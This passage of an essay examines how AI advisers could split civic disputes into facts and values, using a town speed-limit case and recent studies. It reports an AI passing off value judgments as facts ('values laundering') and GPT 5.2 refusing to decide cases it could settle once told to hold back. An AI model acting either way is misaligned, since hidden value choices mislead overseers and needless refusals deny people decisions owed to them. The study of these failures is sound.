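Current models don't seem very good at this. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models 43 planning tasks in which a simulated person knew facts that were missing from the records. In one task, the models had to plan door-to-door rides with two vehicles. Vehicle 1 had to return by 10:00 instead of 11:40, which changed the best plan. Vehicle 2 also had a deadline missing from the records, but that one didn't change the best plan.

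Across the tasks, the models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan, only slightly more than the 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't change it.

Whether a fact matters can also depend on other facts. In the same task, a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference by itself but changed the best plan once the other missing facts were known. Suppose the best estimates for the speed limit are 2 injuries prevented and 50,000 hours lost, but the true figures might be 2.4 and 45,000. Ana would still oppose the limit if only one figure changed. If both changed, she would support it, because 2.4 × 20,000 = 48,000, which is more than 45,000. An AI that checked one figure at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

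Asking people doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. In sessions with human participants, 43% of replies to an incorrect plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. The researchers had asked participants to answer only questions about specific objects, which may explain some of these omissions. Still, the result suggests an AI should ask the council specific questions, such as what preventing an injury is worth, and not just whether it has any concerns.

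### Controlling the estimate

Under the value-remainder policy, small changes in the estimate can decide whether anyone gets a vote:

| The AI's estimate | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2.4 injuries | The old limit stays, without a vote |
| 2.6 injuries | The town votes |
| 4.9 injuries | The town votes |
| 5.1 injuries | The new limit comes in, without a vote |

An official who expects to lose the vote can avoid it by changing the estimate by less than one injury. Whoever builds the AI or chooses its data can do the same, perhaps without noticing. Choosing between police and hospital records could easily change the estimate by more than that.

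Reporting a range helps, because an AI that reports "2 to 3" can't also say that the value question makes no difference. But people can manipulate ranges too. Someone who wants to avoid a vote can make the range too narrow, and someone who prefers the old limit can make it so wide that the town keeps commissioning studies.

The town could reduce this risk by having outside forecasters set the range before they know residents' thresholds, and having residents state their thresholds before they see the range. Then neither group could easily adjust its answer to get the result it wanted, the way people could in Florida's recount.

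### When an AI presents values as facts

The most serious objection to the value-remainder policy is that the AI may make value judgments while claiming to settle the facts. Caputo calls this "values laundering". An AI might tell the town that the lower limit "isn't worth the delay" without disclosing that it used Ben's value for an injury. It might also count injuries and travel time but ignore whether children feel safe walking to school, or demand stronger evidence of benefits than of drawbacks.

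Human advisers do this too, and Caputo notes that scholars have made the same complaint about scientific advice to governments. But it is a particular problem for this policy because when the AI concludes that no value disagreement is left, it doesn't escalate anything, so nobody has an obvious reason to check its work.

The best protection is to publish how the AI divided the question. For the speed limit, this could fit on one page that lists:

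- the range for injuries and for hours lost, with sources
- any effects the analysis left out
- the value of an injury at which the recommendation would change

People should also be able to appeal against how the AI divides a dispute into facts and values. In *Rationalize*, Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues (2026) propose letting users object to a particular part of an AI's reasoning, for example by saying that an assumption is wrong, a consequence is missing or the point of view doesn't match their own. They haven't tested the idea. A resident could object that the AI had treated every hour of delay as equally bad, whether it fell on an ambulance or on a driver going to the beach. A person or panel would need to hear these appeals, because otherwise the AI would be judging its own work.

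Appeals could become a burden. Caputo describes a recent revision of the American air quality standard for fine particles, which took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page introduction to change one number. He argues that long procedures favour people who can afford to use them. A town could allow appeals only over mistakes that would change the decision or whether people get a vote.

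### When one mistake affects many decisions

Suppose 100 towns each ask a different engineer about speed limits, and each engineer has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake. About 10 towns will get bad advice, and they may notice when they compare it with what other towns were told. If all 100 towns ask the same AI, and it has a 10% chance of making a mistake that affects every town, the average number of bad decisions is the same. But there is a 10% chance that every town gets it wrong, and comparing advice won't reveal the mistake.

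Afane and colleagues describe a similar case in Michigan, where the state's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud in 2015. Many lost wages or tax refunds before anyone found the errors.

One remedy is for people to review a random sample of cases in full, including cases the AI classifies as easy. Asking a second AI is less reliable because it may make the same mistake. Caputo also proposes that agencies treat some updates to an AI as changes to the rules it applies. If an update raised the estimate from 2.4 injuries to 2.6 in dozens of similar towns, it would change who got a vote, even though no council had changed its policy.

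### When the losing side rejects the facts

If the AI says the lower limit would prevent only 1 injury, Ana loses without a vote. She may suspect the number is wrong. People often accept factual corrections from an AI, but participants in the experiments that showed this weren't asked to give up a policy they wanted.

It isn't enough for the AI to be accurate. Christiano now accepts that for a democracy to work, citizens need reasonable confidence that experts are pursuing the aims citizens have chosen, and some way to respond when they lose that confidence. He once thought it was enough for experts to pursue those aims. Citizens don't have to understand the science themselves, because rival experts have an incentive to expose one another's mistakes.

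The town could therefore give the AI's data to an expert Ana trusts. The expert doesn't need to agree with the AI about the exact number. If the expert thinks the limit would prevent 2 injuries, Ana should still oppose it by her own values. If the expert finds good evidence that it would prevent 3, the town has a value disagreement after all and should vote.

Ana may reject the result anyway. The town could then try a contingency plan like the one for the rhinos. It would keep the old limit but agree to reconsider it if injuries fall by more than expected in a nearby town with a lower limit.

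### People's say on uncertain facts

A vote can't change how many injuries a speed limit would prevent. This is a reason to exclude residents from the factual question, though doing so might seem unfair because they will also live with the consequences if the experts are wrong. Robinson makes a similar point about the cinema. If the AI knows that it is closed, it needn't give any weight to the friend who thinks it is open, but if the AI doesn't know, it can use both friends' beliefs as evidence.

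Residents should therefore be able to give evidence, such as reports of crashes that never reached the police. Experts or forecasters can then use that evidence to set the range, perhaps through something like a science court or a betting market. Christiano also thinks citizens have a role in developing expert knowledge, because experts need to respond to the variety of interests in a society.

People have a stronger claim to decide what to do about the uncertainty. Two residents could accept the range of 1 to 6 and value an injury equally but still disagree about how strong the evidence should be before the town slows anyone down. As with the village well, this is a value disagreement, so the AI should pass it to people even though it looks like an argument about evidence.

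### Can AI systems hold back when facts are missing?

All of these policies except escalating everything require an AI to recognise when it doesn't know enough to decide. Afane and colleagues tested this with 250 questions about unemployment benefits in Colorado, which they developed with the state's labour department. In 56% of the questions, they removed between one and four facts that a competent official would need, so the right answer was that nobody could decide yet.

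Four AI systems received the relevant laws and official guidance. The table shows how often each system answered correctly and includes two attempts to improve the results.

| System | All necessary facts given | Necessary facts missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% |
| GPT 5.2 with detailed instructions to hold back | 68% | 90% |
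| Staged checklist | 89% | 89% |

The four ordinary systems averaged only 15% when facts were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of those cases, although nothing in them disqualified the claimant.

This probably exaggerates the problem, because the standard prompt included an instruction to "provide clear determination". Detailed instructions to hold back only partly solved the problem. With them, GPT 5.2 became much better at identifying missing facts, but it also began refusing to decide cases that it had enough facts to settle.

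The staged checklist worked better. It has four steps:

1. List everything the law requires for a decision.
2. Check which requirements the facts of the case address.
3. Review that check and decide whether any important fact is missing.
4. Decide the case only if nothing important is missing. Otherwise, say what else an official needs to find out.

The system used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had done badly by itself. Separating the steps seems to have helped, because accuracy fell from 89% to 78% when the researchers combined the first three steps.

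The researchers removed facts cleanly from these cases, but in a real case the claimant and employer may give conflicting accounts or disagree about which facts matter. The study covered only one area of law in one state, where the legislature had already made most of the value choices. It shows that an AI can learn to notice a missing fact, but not that it can notice when a decision depends on a value choice nobody has made.

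A town could try a similar checklist with an extra line for values. Before recommending a speed limit, the AI would need a range for injuries, a range for hours lost and residents' thresholds. If it didn't have the thresholds, it would have to ask for them instead of making up a value for an injury. Nobody seems to have tested a checklist like this.

### Sending people one part of a decision

When an AI does escalate a case, it can pass on only part of it. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied whether people could judge only a few parts of a decision while an AI judged the rest. They used 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and ethics.

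AI models were poor reviewers by themselves. Of 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected, GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 2,166. But its scores were useful in combination with a few human judgments. The researchers tried to predict the average score that reviewers gave each paper, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Information used | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini's scores on all ten aspects | About 0.70 points |
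| Those scores plus human judgments on three aspects | 0.475 points |
| Human judgments on all ten aspects | 0.481 points |

The three aspects were the quality of the evidence, originality and significance. The method selects aspects that matter to the final score and for which the AI's ratings poorly predict what people will think. A large gap between the AI's ratings and people's isn't enough for an aspect to be selected, because a consistent gap can be corrected. If an AI always scores clarity two points too high, the researchers can subtract two points without asking anyone.

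These results are probably optimistic, because no reviewer judged just three aspects. The researchers used a language model to extract "human judgments" from existing reviews, which came with the scores the researchers were trying to predict. Matching past scores also doesn't show that the conference would make better decisions.

Still, the approach works well for the speed limit dispute. An AI could supply the traffic estimates and ask the council only what preventing an injury is worth.

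The main danger is that a method like this can overlook concerns that people rarely mention. It never selected ethics, because only 1.6–3.8% of the reviews discussed it. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend that institutions choose some factors, such as ethics, safety and privacy, for people to judge every time, regardless of the statistics. Doing this for ethics required one more human judgment per paper and barely changed the accuracy of the predictions. A town would need a similar rule for objections like Carla's. If few residents had ever said that the town has no right to slow down careful drivers, an AI that relied on past debates would probably never ask about it.
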